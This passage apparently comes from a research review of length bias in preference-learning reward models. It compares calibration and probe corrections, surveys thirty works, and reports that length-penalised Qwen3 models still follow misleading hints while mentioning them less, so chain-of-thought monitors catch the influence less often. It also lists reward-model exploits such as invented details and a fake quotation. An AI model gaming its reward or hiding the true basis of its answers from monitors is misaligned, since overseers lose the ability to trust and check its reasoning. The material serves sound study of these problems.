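| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias relocated |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. Average length also falls by one standard deviation in each row.

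To distinguish them, a developer can train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare the quality and other features of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient if the developer can measure quality and has listed the features that matter. A bias that moves to an unlisted feature can still go unnoticed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting policy. Choosing the best of several samples with each reward can substitute for training and takes less compute.

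Fixed test sets are still useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on the RewardBench test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked and 0.61 with how well PPO worked. These correlations are imperfect, so a correction could score well on a fixed test set and still do harm.

### Two corrections and a survey of thirty works

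Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of check to two of the corrections described earlier, Huang and colleagues' calibration curve and Fein and colleagues' linear probe. They used each of five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt, with and without a correction. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, then the length-controlled win rate of the corrected choices against the uncorrected ones.

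| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05, 50.4% | +0.01, 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10, 48.7% | −0.01, 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07, 50.1% | +0.09, 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14, 48.2% | +0.03, 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23, 51.2% | +0.04, 51.8% |

Calibration worked very well by the usual measure, cutting the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But selection is among answers to the same prompt, and there calibration left all four recent reward models favouring short answers. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it left all five models favouring long answers, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

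The reversal probably comes from differences between prompts. Some everyday requests need long answers, and these score well, so a curve fitted to the pooled scores subtracts too much for length. Hard mathematics problems tend to get long answers that score badly, so the curve there adds credit for length.

The probe did better, with a significant loss only for the AllenAI model. However, Lamparth and Fein helped develop the probe, and they ran the calibration at its default strength, although it has a setting to adjust this. Most of the win rates are also within two points of 50%. There is stronger evidence that the pooled correlation did not predict which reward models would choose worse answers.

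Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests above. Twelve reported better results from the resulting policies or selections but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence in its answers. Many of the corrections may well have worked, since the survey's main finding is that measurements were missing.

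### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Length penalties on written reasoning might also lead the policy to drop the parts that explain its answer. Two experiments gave models misleading hints and checked whether the hints' influence showed in the reasoning. In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026), Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters kept most of their accuracy after training with a length penalty. The hints swayed their answers about as much as before, but the models mentioned them less often in their reasoning, so a monitor detected the influence less often.

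In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, Luc Feron and a co-author found that Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B were more faithful on a hint test after GRPO training on mathematics with a length penalty. The two researchers also saw some shortcuts and laziness.

Both experiments measure what the text reveals about a hint, not how much a human reader learns from it. Long reasoning also takes more effort to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and changes of direction against a text's legibility, partly because of research on readers' mental effort. A shorter text could therefore be easier to follow and still omit the reason for the answer.

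### Flat and rising curves

A flat length curve does not rule out exploitation. Wang and colleagues, whose audit Lamparth and colleagues summarise, tested Skywork-Llama-8B with rewrites that kept each answer the same length. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that a strong judge model disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that learned any of these could raise its reward without changing the length of its answers, although Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

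An increase in length does not prove exploitation either. Cliff without partial credit used 227 more tokens per answer than GRPO and was four points more accurate.
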